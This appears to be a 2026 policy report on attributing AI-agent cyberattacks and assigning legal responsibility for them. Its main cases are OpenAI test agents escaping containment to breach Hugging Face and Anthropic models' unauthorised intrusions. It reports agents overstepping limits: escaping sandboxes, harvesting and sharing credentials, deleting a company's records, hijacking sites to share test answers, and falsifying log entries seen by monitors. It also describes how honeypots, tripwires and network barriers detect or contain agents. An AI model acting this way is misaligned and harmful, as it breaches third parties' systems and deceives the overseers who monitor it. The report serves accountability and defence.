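By 16 July Hugging Face had concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. The company had seen thousands of actions spread over many short-lived machines, and the tools resembled a framework for AI security research.

The recovered actions average about 160 an hour, which an ordinary program could easily exceed, so the pace alone is weak evidence of an AI agent. An agent is a better explanation when the intruder works fast, without breaks, and changes its approach at each new obstacle. A skilled team with good software could leave similar traces, so a victim's logs are usually enough to make an AI attacker probable but not certain.

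Honeypots can provide more direct evidence. These are fake systems with no legitimate users, so anyone who tries to break in is suspect. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research hid instructions in a honeypot's responses that an AI agent might follow but a person or simple program would not, and measured how quickly the intruder replied. In about three months they recorded roughly 8.1 million attack attempts and found eight possible AI agents. Nobody knows how many of the attackers were actually AI agents, so the method's error rate can't be calculated from this trial.

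An alarm is more likely to be correct when AI attackers are more common. Suppose a test catches 80% of agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. If one attempt in a million comes from an agent, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is correct, but if one in ten does, about 99% are. Agents are much more common than in 2024, so a decoy's alarm is more likely to be correct now. But developers are training agents to ignore instructions hidden in what they read, which protects the agents from hijackers and also makes them harder to catch with decoys.

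OpenAI plans to add "deception-based tripwires" to its own research network. A common kind is a fake password that nobody has a reason to use, so any attempt to use it sets off an alarm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face collected every credential they could find and shared them, so they might well have triggered one. When an alarm goes off, a developer can also check which of its agents was active, which an outside victim cannot do.

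### Identifying the model

On 16 July Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were wrong. Two OpenAI models were responsible, one of them unreleased.

The SANS analysis describes the agents' use of exposed credentials and unknown flaws as a pattern that any defender would recognise, so their methods did not identify them. A model's answers can be more distinctive. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a tool that sends carefully chosen questions to an application and compares the answers with those of known models. The tool distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, using as few as eight questions.

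An error rate of up to one in 20 is too high to accuse a company on this evidence alone, and a victim's error rate would probably be higher because victims can rarely question an intruder. The method also needs samples from each candidate model, and no outsider had samples from OpenAI's research model. A tool that always picks the closest match would have picked the wrong model, possibly one from a different company.

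Logs on the attacker's own machine are better evidence. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*, researchers at OpenAnalysis recovered an attacker's files, which described break-ins at at least 14 companies. The files showed that Claude did most of the work and that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did less. An attacker could forge such logs, but the models' developers can check them against their own records.

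### How OpenAI connected the two investigations

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice what its agents were doing. The dates below come mainly from its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | | Around this date, a team notices an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | | An alert leads responders to the hacking test; they let it continue |
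| 5 July | | After an outage and another alert, responders find that someone has gained administrator-level control of the internal software store |
| 11 July | Agents enter production servers | |
| 13 July | The company cuts off the intruder | |
| 16 July | The company discloses the attack without knowing its source | |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
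| 19 July | | A new alert leads responders to begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | The company confirms that its evidence matches OpenAI's | Responders find Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files |
| 21 July | | OpenAI publicly acknowledges that its models were responsible |

The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network and gave no sign of a link to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files saved from the outside storage account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says this was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of OpenAI's software store in its own evidence.

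Each of these matches has another possible explanation. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where other intruders could have found them too. The password to the storage account had also leaked onto the public internet. The server name is stronger evidence, but someone who wanted to frame OpenAI could have planted it.

The three matches are much stronger evidence together. If each had a one in 20 chance of being a coincidence, and they were independent, the chance that all three were coincidences would be one in 8,000. But they were not fully independent, because a thief who had found the agents' files could have produced all three.

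OpenAI could rule that out because it had transcripts of its agents carrying out the attack. Hugging Face had the server name, which might eventually have led the police to OpenAI, but only OpenAI could tell which test had used the server and which agent had sent each command. If OpenAI had deleted its transcripts or kept quiet, Hugging Face would have had a good lead but no proof.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but detecting an attack in old records is easier than recognising a new kind of attack as it happens.

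### The Anthropic and Binance cases

Anthropic found the attacks by rereading its test runs in July, not through a victim's complaint. It already knew the model, the account and the operator, but had to discover that attacks had occurred and whom they had hit. The first two victims it reached had not noticed the attacks, so an investigation that relied on their complaints might never have begun.

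The theft from Binance took place on or about 29 October, and the FBI blamed North Korea two days later (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). American authorities had previously linked the hacking group, TraderTraitor, to other large cryptocurrency thefts. The FBI published a list of the group's cryptocurrency addresses and asked companies to block payments from them. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the thieves made thousands of seemingly automated transactions to hide where the money came from.

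Anyone can follow stolen cryptocurrency from one address to another on a public ledger, but the ledger does not show who controls an address. Investigators need other evidence to establish that, such as similarities to earlier thefts. Identifying the AI model would have revealed little about the attacker, because the hijacked tool belonged to Binance.

### Open-weight models, stolen accounts and false clues

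If an attacker runs an open-weight model, the developer has no transcripts that could confirm a match. Further training can also change how the model answers questions, which makes it harder to recognise. Even if investigators identify the model with certainty, everyone who downloaded it is a suspect, so they have to rely on ordinary evidence such as payments, rented servers and the attacker's mistakes. A cloud company's billing records can partly replace the developer's logs, but not if the attacker owns the hardware.

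When an attacker uses a stolen account, the developer's logs identify the account's owner instead of the attacker. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and ran up a large bill (METR, 2026). If they had used it to attack someone, the developer's records would have pointed to METR. Investigators should therefore treat the account name as only a starting point and check where the requests came from and whether they fit the owner's usual activity.

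Attackers can also plant false clues. The malicious software that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained forged details that pointed to North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. AI agents make such deception easier because they can imitate another group's language, working hours and tools. Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity even in an attack that nobody had planned. Investigators should give most weight to records that the attacker could not have accessed.

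### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that others could use to find out what the system is and who is responsible for it. The proposal reports no measured error rates. Identifiers would help most with honest operators whose agents go wrong, since a criminal would leave the identifier off or copy someone else's. A website could refuse agents without identifiers, but it would first have to recognise them as agents.

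Identifiers also need protection from theft. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, accidentally exposed 1.5 million secret tokens that its agents used to prove their identity. Anyone who obtained one might have been able to pose as another person's agent.

A simpler measure is for developers to give each of their own agents a separate key. OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for its software store, so a login did not show which agent was acting. Wijk and colleagues later had to search the transcripts to work out which agent wrote each message. Separate keys would have made it easier for OpenAI to identify the agents, but would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents reached it through someone else's machine and used stolen credentials.

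### When a developer investigates itself

A developer that investigates its own models has a reason to play down its mistakes. The SANS analysis points out that the developer can also have a reason to exaggerate, because a story about a dangerously capable model also serves as marketing. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points that OpenAI released alongside it. OpenAI later published a much longer technical report.

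Anthropic's first account needed several corrections. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found some that its July search had missed, including those of the fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic's later account was also less favourable to its models. Anthropic now reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had deleted a real company's records as well as reading them, and withdrew its confident claims about what the models had believed. To test those claims, researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added signs that its targets were real. The model largely kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

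Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these corrections, but they show why a regulator should not close a case on the basis of a developer's first report, even an honest one. Outsiders can also find incidents themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in the institute's own tests.

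The outside review at OpenAI shows how much investigators can do in six days. Wijk and colleagues first had two days and about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI then invited them back twice and gave them a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They substantially revised their report after each visit. To check whether the larger set was complete, they took 100 random messages and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

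This was enough to show which models were involved and how the agents worked together, provided OpenAI's records were genuine. The investigators could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems, and the agreement excluded the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. Hugging Face's separate records are therefore an important check on the basic attribution.

Outsiders need the original data, as a disagreement over falsified records shows. OpenAI wrote that it had not observed any of the agents' attempts to falsify their actions affecting the logs available to its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they received. The two statements may refer to different records, but someone who read only OpenAI's report might have assumed that all the transcripts were reliable.

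METR has since agreed better terms with Anthropic, including eight weeks to investigate and an option to extend. It will see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. A regulator could require similar access after any serious incident and order the developer to preserve its records from the first day.

### How much confidence each response needs

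The confidence required before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If B is the benefit of acting against the right party and H is the harm of acting against the wrong one, acting is worthwhile when the probability of being right exceeds H / (B + H). If a correct warning does nine times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, any confidence above 10% is enough. If a mistaken sanction does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the authority needs more than 95%.

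The percentages in this proposed scale are rough guides, since nobody can calculate such probabilities exactly.

| Level | Typical evidence | What it justifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible, above about 10% | The attacker's behaviour, or a clue that someone could have planted | A warning to defenders, and requests that developers preserve and search their records |
| Probable, above about 50% | Two kinds of evidence from separate sources | A temporary restriction, such as suspending an account or pausing a model |
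| Nearly certain, above about 95% | Matching records from separate organisations, checked by outsiders who have also considered stolen accounts and false clues | A sanction, such as a fine, or a lasting restriction |

Each response also requires different attribution steps. A warning can go out before anyone has identified the model, and it should not name a suspect. A restriction on a model requires investigators to identify the model, but not necessarily the person who used it. A sanction against a person or company requires investigators to identify the operator, which they can sometimes do without knowing the model.

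In the Hugging Face case, the evidence justified a warning on 16 July and a temporary restriction on 20 July. OpenAI's public acknowledgement on 21 July raised confidence in the operator's identity almost to the top level, because a company has little reason to confess falsely to an attack. Whether OpenAI deserved a sanction is a separate legal question.

The authority imposing the response should judge the evidence itself, however confident the accuser sounds. For example, Anthropic published too little for outsiders to check its attribution of the 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A government that has only Anthropic's account should treat the attribution as probable at most.

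This matters most when the suspect is a rival country. Schneier argues that the Hugging Face attack would have become an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. A government that retaliated before OpenAI came forward would have been acting on evidence that justified only a warning.

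## Assigning legal responsibility to states, developers and users

Knowing who ran an AI agent does not establish who is legally responsible for its actions. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but prosecutors had filed no criminal charges by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Most hacking laws punish people who intend to break in, and no one at OpenAI is known to have intended the attack. The rules for states depend less on individual intent, but states rarely face consequences under them.

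### When an attack is a state's own act

The main rules on state responsibility are in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001. International courts treat many of the articles as binding custom, although they are not a treaty. Legal attribution, which means treating an act as a particular state's own, usually works in one of two ways. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as its army or intelligence service. Under Article 8, it is responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control.

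Nayak and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy changes neither rule, because both apply whether a person or a machine carried out the act. This argument is persuasive for a state's own forces. When a military cyber unit releases an agent, the agent is the unit's tool, like a missile, and the state is responsible for the release even if no officer picked the final target.

A state is harder to hold responsible when it works through criminals or contractors. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on abuses by the contras, rebels the United States had financed, trained and equipped to fight Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not make the abuses attributable to the United States, even if it had also helped to choose targets and plan operations. Attribution required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In the Tadić case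 of 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser standard, "overall control" of an organised armed group. The Commission's commentary follows the stricter standard, which the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2007.

Suppose an intelligence service pays a gang $5 million a year and gives it AI agents and a list of 50 foreign companies. If the service orders the gang to attack one of them on Friday, the attack is legally the state's own act. If the gang decides which companies to attack and when, the service probably lacks effective control, so the attacks would not be attributed to the state. The state could still be in breach for supporting them. The International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by backing the contras, although it did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States.

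### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Article 7 is a better guide than the effective control test when a state's own unit runs an AI agent, because the effective control test applies to people outside the government. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its officials do, even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. An AI agent is not an official, but it would be odd if a state could escape responsibility for the agent's actions more easily than for those of a disobedient soldier.

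However, attributing a cyberattack to a state does not by itself establish that the state broke international law. Some rules, such as the ban on coercive interference in another state's affairs, probably require intent, so a state whose AI agent acted in unintended ways might not have broken them.

The test does matter when a contractor runs the agent. Suppose a state closely directs a contractor's operation to copy files from a bank, and the agent disables a hospital's network along the way. Under the Commission's commentary, the state's responsibility depends on whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Disabling the hospital's network to reach the bank looks incidental. If the agent abandoned the bank and began stealing cryptocurrency, the state would have a better defence.

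This gives governments a reason to issue vague orders and supervise loosely, since both weaken the evidence of control. AI agents make that easier because they need fewer instructions than human hackers. Interface counts losing operational control as one sign of an irresponsible state-backed operation. That is a sensible standard for a government deciding how to respond, but it does not change who is legally responsible.

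Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language that would make a state responsible for harm by an autonomous cyber weapon it authorised, even if no person helped choose the target. But the clause covers only actions "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation". If an agent authorised to disrupt an army depot spread to a hospital, the harm to the hospital could fall outside the clause. Existing law is arguably stricter, because Article 7 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility holds a state responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority. Drafters should therefore remove the phrase.

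Better wording would not solve the larger problem of enforcement. Nayak and colleagues examined 11 operations that governments or researchers had attributed to states. They found comparatively strong technical attribution but almost no legal consequences or compensation.

### Whether a state must stop attacks from its territory

A state that had no part in an attack may still be at fault for letting it continue. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Lawyers call the corresponding duty of care "due diligence". In 2015, a UN group of government experts included a similar expectation among its 11 norms for state conduct in cyberspace, but the norms are voluntary.

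The Tallinn Manual 2.0 treats due diligence as binding law. Under the manual, a state must take feasible steps to stop a cyber operation conducted from its territory if the operation affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences. The duty applies if the state knew or should have known about the operation, but it does not require the state to monitor every network in advance.

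Several governments doubt that this duty exists. In statements the UN published in 2021, the United States said it had not found the state practice needed to support a general legal obligation, and the United Kingdom said practice was not yet sufficient. Israel and New Zealand had expressed similar doubts in 2020. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regard the duty as binding.

The American position matters most for escaped agents, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. When OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, the intrusion was not an act of the United States under Article 4 or Article 8. Even on the Tallinn view, the United States probably had no duty to stop it, because there is no public evidence that the government knew about it and the known damage was small.

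A second, more harmful intrusion of the same kind would be harder to excuse, because the US government now knows that such escapes happen and has the power to intervene. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe an export-control directive that made Anthropic suspend access to two of its models, in effect disabling them for every customer. That power strengthens the case that the United States could meet a duty of care. It does not make the companies' attacks acts of the United States, because regulating a company is different from directing a particular operation.

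### Hacking offences when no one meant to break in

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote that a person who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would certainly commit a crime, but that the question is more complex when the intruder is an AI agent. The Act's main intrusion offences, including one that covers reckless damage, require someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation.

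Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI, and how the attack differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread to thousands of computers and brought many of them to a halt. He had not meant to cause damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers without permission. OpenAI did not want damage either, but it differs from Morris in that it meant its agents to stay inside a test network.

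The agents' own reasoning cannot supply the missing proof of intent, because an agent is not a legal person. One agent wrote that it had permission to attack only the test server. If an employee had written that and attacked Hugging Face anyway, prosecutors would have had excellent evidence of intent. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that an AI agent cannot violate the hacking law, though its user might, as Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reported.

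Prosecutors also cannot simply treat the agent as an employee and attribute its reasoning to the company. A corporation can be guilty of crimes that its human staff commit for it, but its liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. Prosecutors would need to find someone at OpenAI who knew that agents were entering an outside company's systems and let them continue. The staff who dealt with the alert of 27 June knew that agents had misused the internal network, but that does not establish that they knew about the outside intrusion.

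Lawmakers could change what the offence requires. According to Mills, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Britain's equivalent law dates from 1990, and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the possibility of an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause cyber harm.

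Recklessness is a better standard for a crime than negligence. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason, while a negligent person may not have noticed the risk. An engineer who faced prison for an honest mistake would have a strong reason to keep quiet about it. The offence should cover running a system as well as releasing one, because OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the work at Hugging Face.

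### Negligence, strict liability and duties to report

Under negligence law, a company owes compensation for an attack it did not intend if its failure to take reasonable care caused the loss. The American judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it prevents multiplied by the probability of that harm.

Suppose a developer could seal its test network for $2 million, removing a 5% chance of an escape that costs outsiders $100 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so failing to spend the $2 million is negligent. If the chance were 1%, the expected loss would be $1 million, and the developer would not be negligent if it left the network as it was. Courts rarely have numbers this precise, so the two sides would argue over how likely an escape looked beforehand, and the developer's internal alerts would be the main evidence.

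Negligence law also leaves many victims of cyberattacks without compensation. American courts often refuse to award damages for financial losses when the defendant has not injured the victim or damaged their property. A supplier that loses $40 million because a cyberattack shut down its customer's factory might recover nothing, even if the AI's developer was plainly careless.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply the rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Victims don't have to prove what went wrong inside a company whose records they cannot see.

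Strict liability also discourages risky tests that have little value. Anthropic found six intrusions in 141,006 test runs, or about 43 per million. If each intrusion cost its victims $500,000 (an invented figure), a developer that ran a million tests at that rate would owe about $21 million, or $21 a test. It would then have a reason to drop any test worth less than $21 to it. Under negligence, a careful developer would owe nothing, so liability would not limit how many tests it ran.

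One objection to strict liability for these tests is that it could discourage developers from checking for dangerous abilities before release. The objection is weaker if strict liability also applies to models after release, because a developer that skipped a $21 test would then risk paying much more for an attack that the test might have helped to prevent.

Victims cannot claim under either system if they do not know about the attack. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes OpenAI agents that hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May 2026 to share test answers. OpenAI did not disclose these incidents until outside researchers found them. It probably had no legal duty to disclose them, because state AI laws set high thresholds for reporting.

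A simple remedy would be to require developers to notify the owner of any system their agents enter without permission, regardless of the size of the loss. OpenAI has voluntarily notified more than 100 organisations. A legal duty would set a deadline and apply to companies that would not otherwise give notice.

### The developer, the operator or the owner of the weak system

When an agent escapes a developer's test, the developer is also the operator, so there is no need to choose which of them to hold responsible. In other cases, the operator is the natural first defendant, having given the agent its goal and access to tools. But an operator may be a criminal who has no money or lives beyond the reach of the courts. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that responsibility becomes harder to trace when a few people run very large numbers of agents.

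The main argument for making the developer pay is that it chooses the safeguards, so it can reduce the risk for everyone at once. It can also spread the cost of claims across its customers. This argument works well for a commercial model that the developer can monitor and withdraw, but less well for an open-weight model, which the developer no longer controls. A court could still judge whether publishing an open-weight model was careless, given what tests had shown at the time.

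The owner of the breached system may have been able to prevent the attack at the lowest cost. If a company ignored a free patch for a year, there is a good case for reducing its compensation. That case does not apply if the attacker used a zero-day vulnerability, because the owner had no patch to install. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, argues that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from "AI companies' unsafe experiments".

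Courts can also divide the loss, and the rule for who pays a missing party's share can matter more than the percentages. Suppose an attack costs a company $10 million, and a court puts 60% of the blame on a thief who has vanished, 25% on the developer for weak safeguards and 15% on the company for a missing patch. If each party owes only its own share, the company recovers $2.5 million. Under joint liability, the developer also owes the thief's share, and the company recovers $8.5 million.

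A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A victim still has to prove negligence or some other wrong to hold a defendant liable.

### The European investigations and the research exemption

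Under the EU's AI Act, companies that build the most powerful models must evaluate and limit the dangers. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents about their incidents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests to developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

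The Commission is now preparing formal investigations of both companies. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that these could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before the model goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover either company's incidents, because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources gave the opposing view, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

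The Act supports both readings. Besides the exclusion, it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. If the exclusion covered all development work, the word "development" in that requirement would have very little effect, though it could still apply to further work on a model already on the market.

That distinction would separate the two models OpenAI was testing in the Hugging Face case. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market at the time, the exclusion gives OpenAI little protection for Sol's part in the attack. OpenAI has a stronger argument that the exclusion covers the unreleased research model, which did about 95% of the work.

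A research exemption lets scientists work without a regulator's approval at each step, which makes sense while an experiment's effects stay inside the laboratory but much less sense once an agent enters someone else's computer. Developers also switch off safeguards during some tests, so a blanket exemption would cover models when they are most dangerous. The EU could end the exemption when a test affects an outsider's system, and require developers to show beforehand that they have contained the test.

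The Commission also wants to know whether the breaches hit organisations based in the EU. The German wiki would be one such victim, but OpenAI's agents reached it in May, before the AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August. The attack on Hugging Face and the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July also happened before that date. The companies may therefore argue that the incidents happened too early for enforcement, in addition to any arguments about research.

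### The American investigations and lawsuits

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

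This approach avoids the problem of criminal intent because the FTC would not have to prove that anyone meant to attack Hugging Face. It could compare what a company told its customers about safety with what the company did. But a developer that made no safety promises would be harder to accuse of deception, though the agency could still call its conduct unfair. For a first violation of the general ban, the FTC can usually order a company to change its practices but cannot fine it.

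California's lawsuit also relies on consumer protection. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the company had misled the public about its testing and created a public nuisance, a condition that harms the community at large. Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

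The 80 incidents support the claim that OpenAI could have foreseen further escapes. But a court judging the decisions of early July would have to count only the incidents that OpenAI knew about by then, so the alerts of May and June are better evidence.

The complaint and OpenAI's technical report also differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. According to the technical report, the discovery began with OpenAI's own alert of 19 July. The report's version is better for OpenAI, but in both versions the discovery came days after Hugging Face had ended the attack.

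*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order to stop the harm, repayment of unjust profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. The total fine would depend on what the court counts as a violation. It would be $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, but could reach $25 billion if it counted each of 10 million misled users.

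OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company faces. Anthropic's incidents lend this some support, and according to *Media Monitor*, Google has confirmed that its Gemini model hacked other companies. But courts generally treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, not proof of it, because a whole industry can be careless.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. It wants the court to prevent further hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

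The word "knowingly" is one obstacle for the nonprofit, since knowing that agents misbehave is different from knowing that they will enter a particular company's servers. Another is that the hacking law gives the right to sue to the owner of the affected computers, and Hugging Face has chosen not to. The nonprofit will probably have to show that it can sue on some other legal basis.

### Four scenarios

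The table applies these rules to four kinds of attack, assuming that investigators have already traced each attack as far as the evidence allows. "Gap" marks situations in which no one is clearly responsible.

| Scenario | State | Developer | Operator | Gap | Proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A state orders an attack | Responsible if its own unit attacks or it instructs a proxy | Liable only if its own carelessness contributed | Officials may have immunity abroad; a proxy can face charges | A loosely supervised proxy's agent goes beyond the mission | A treaty clause covering agents that exceed their instructions |
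| A criminal uses a commercial model | At fault only if it knowingly lets the attacks continue, and some states doubt even that | Possibly negligent if its safeguards were weak | Guilty of hacking | The criminal is out of reach and the developer was careful | Joint liability if the developer was careless; a compensation fund if it was not |
| A criminal uses an open-weight model | Same as for a commercial model | Hard to sue, unless publishing the model was careless | Guilty of hacking, if anyone can find the person | The criminal is unknown and publication was reasonable | A compensation fund |
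| A developer's agent escapes a test | Not the state's act; a duty to intervene is disputed | Same company as the operator | Probably no hacking offence without intent; civil liability depends on proof of carelessness | The developer was careful, or no victim sues | Strict liability, a duty to notify victims and an offence of reckless operation |

Real cases can fall into more than one row. In the 2025 espionage campaign, a group that Anthropic described as Chinese state-sponsored used a commercial model. China would be responsible if the group was part of its government or acted on its instructions, but "state-sponsored" could also mean that China only gave the group money and encouragement, which would not be enough.

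Open-weight models leave the widest gap in liability, because victims may have neither an identifiable attacker nor a careless developer to sue. Shipping offers a precedent for a compensation fund. Companies that receive oil by sea pay into an international fund, which compensates victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's liability does not cover the damage. AI companies could pay into a similar fund in proportion to their revenue. A careful developer would then pay the same rate as a careless one, so the fund should be able to reclaim money from any developer that a court later finds negligent. A levy on revenue would also collect little from organisations that give their models away, even though the fund would exist largely because of those models.

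## Choosing controls on development and release

A model can contribute to a serious cyberattack in four ways. An agent can escape during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A thief can copy the model, a customer can misuse it, or the developer can publish its parameters, which lets anyone run it. Most controls address only one or two of these. Identity checks on customers, for example, would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because no customer took part in it.

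| Control | Route it closes | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline training and testing | Escape | Delays, and the loss of tasks that need the live web | An agent reaches an outside system |
| Monitoring and a power to halt | Escape | Computing power and staff on call | Late alarms, or runs that continue after an order to stop |
| Written safety arguments | Escape | Staff time and later starts | An incident disproves an assumption |
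| Outside evaluators | Escape and misuse | Time, and more places from which a model can escape | Serious problems surface only after the evaluators have finished |
| Protection of model weights | Theft | Slower research | Unexplained transfers, or a copy in someone else's hands |
| Refusals and misuse filters | Misuse | Blocked defenders | Attackers' files show the model doing the work |
| Identity checks and trusted access | Misuse | Exclusion of small or unknown users | A vetted account appears in an attack |
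| Delayed publication of parameters | Open-weight use | Later benefits for honest users | A similar open-weight model appears before defenders are ready |
| Government orders on release | Misuse | Loss of service, including for defenders | Attackers switch to other models |

### Training and testing without the internet

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its leading models on research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

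These changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the network restrictions and asked a public chatbot a question, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The question did no known harm, but the agent had escaped a network that OpenAI had spent two months strengthening.

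OpenAI stopped that run and then halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that it announced the wider halt only on 25 September. OpenAI will not resume training the model that escaped. It planned to start a new run instead, so the incident delayed its work by more than 11 days.

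OpenAI now trains its leading models entirely offline. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the safety document the company published on 18 November, describes three barriers. One limits what the agent may do, another separates its work from the underlying computer, and the last cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet.

Several barriers are better than one, but the protection they give weakens as the number of agents grows. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting past each barrier. With two independent barriers, its chance of escaping is one in 10,000. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem this year. If that many agents all tried to escape, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. A third barrier would reduce it to about 1%. The barriers also have to be independent, and in July they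 were not, because the agents used the same software service to exchange messages and to reach the internet.

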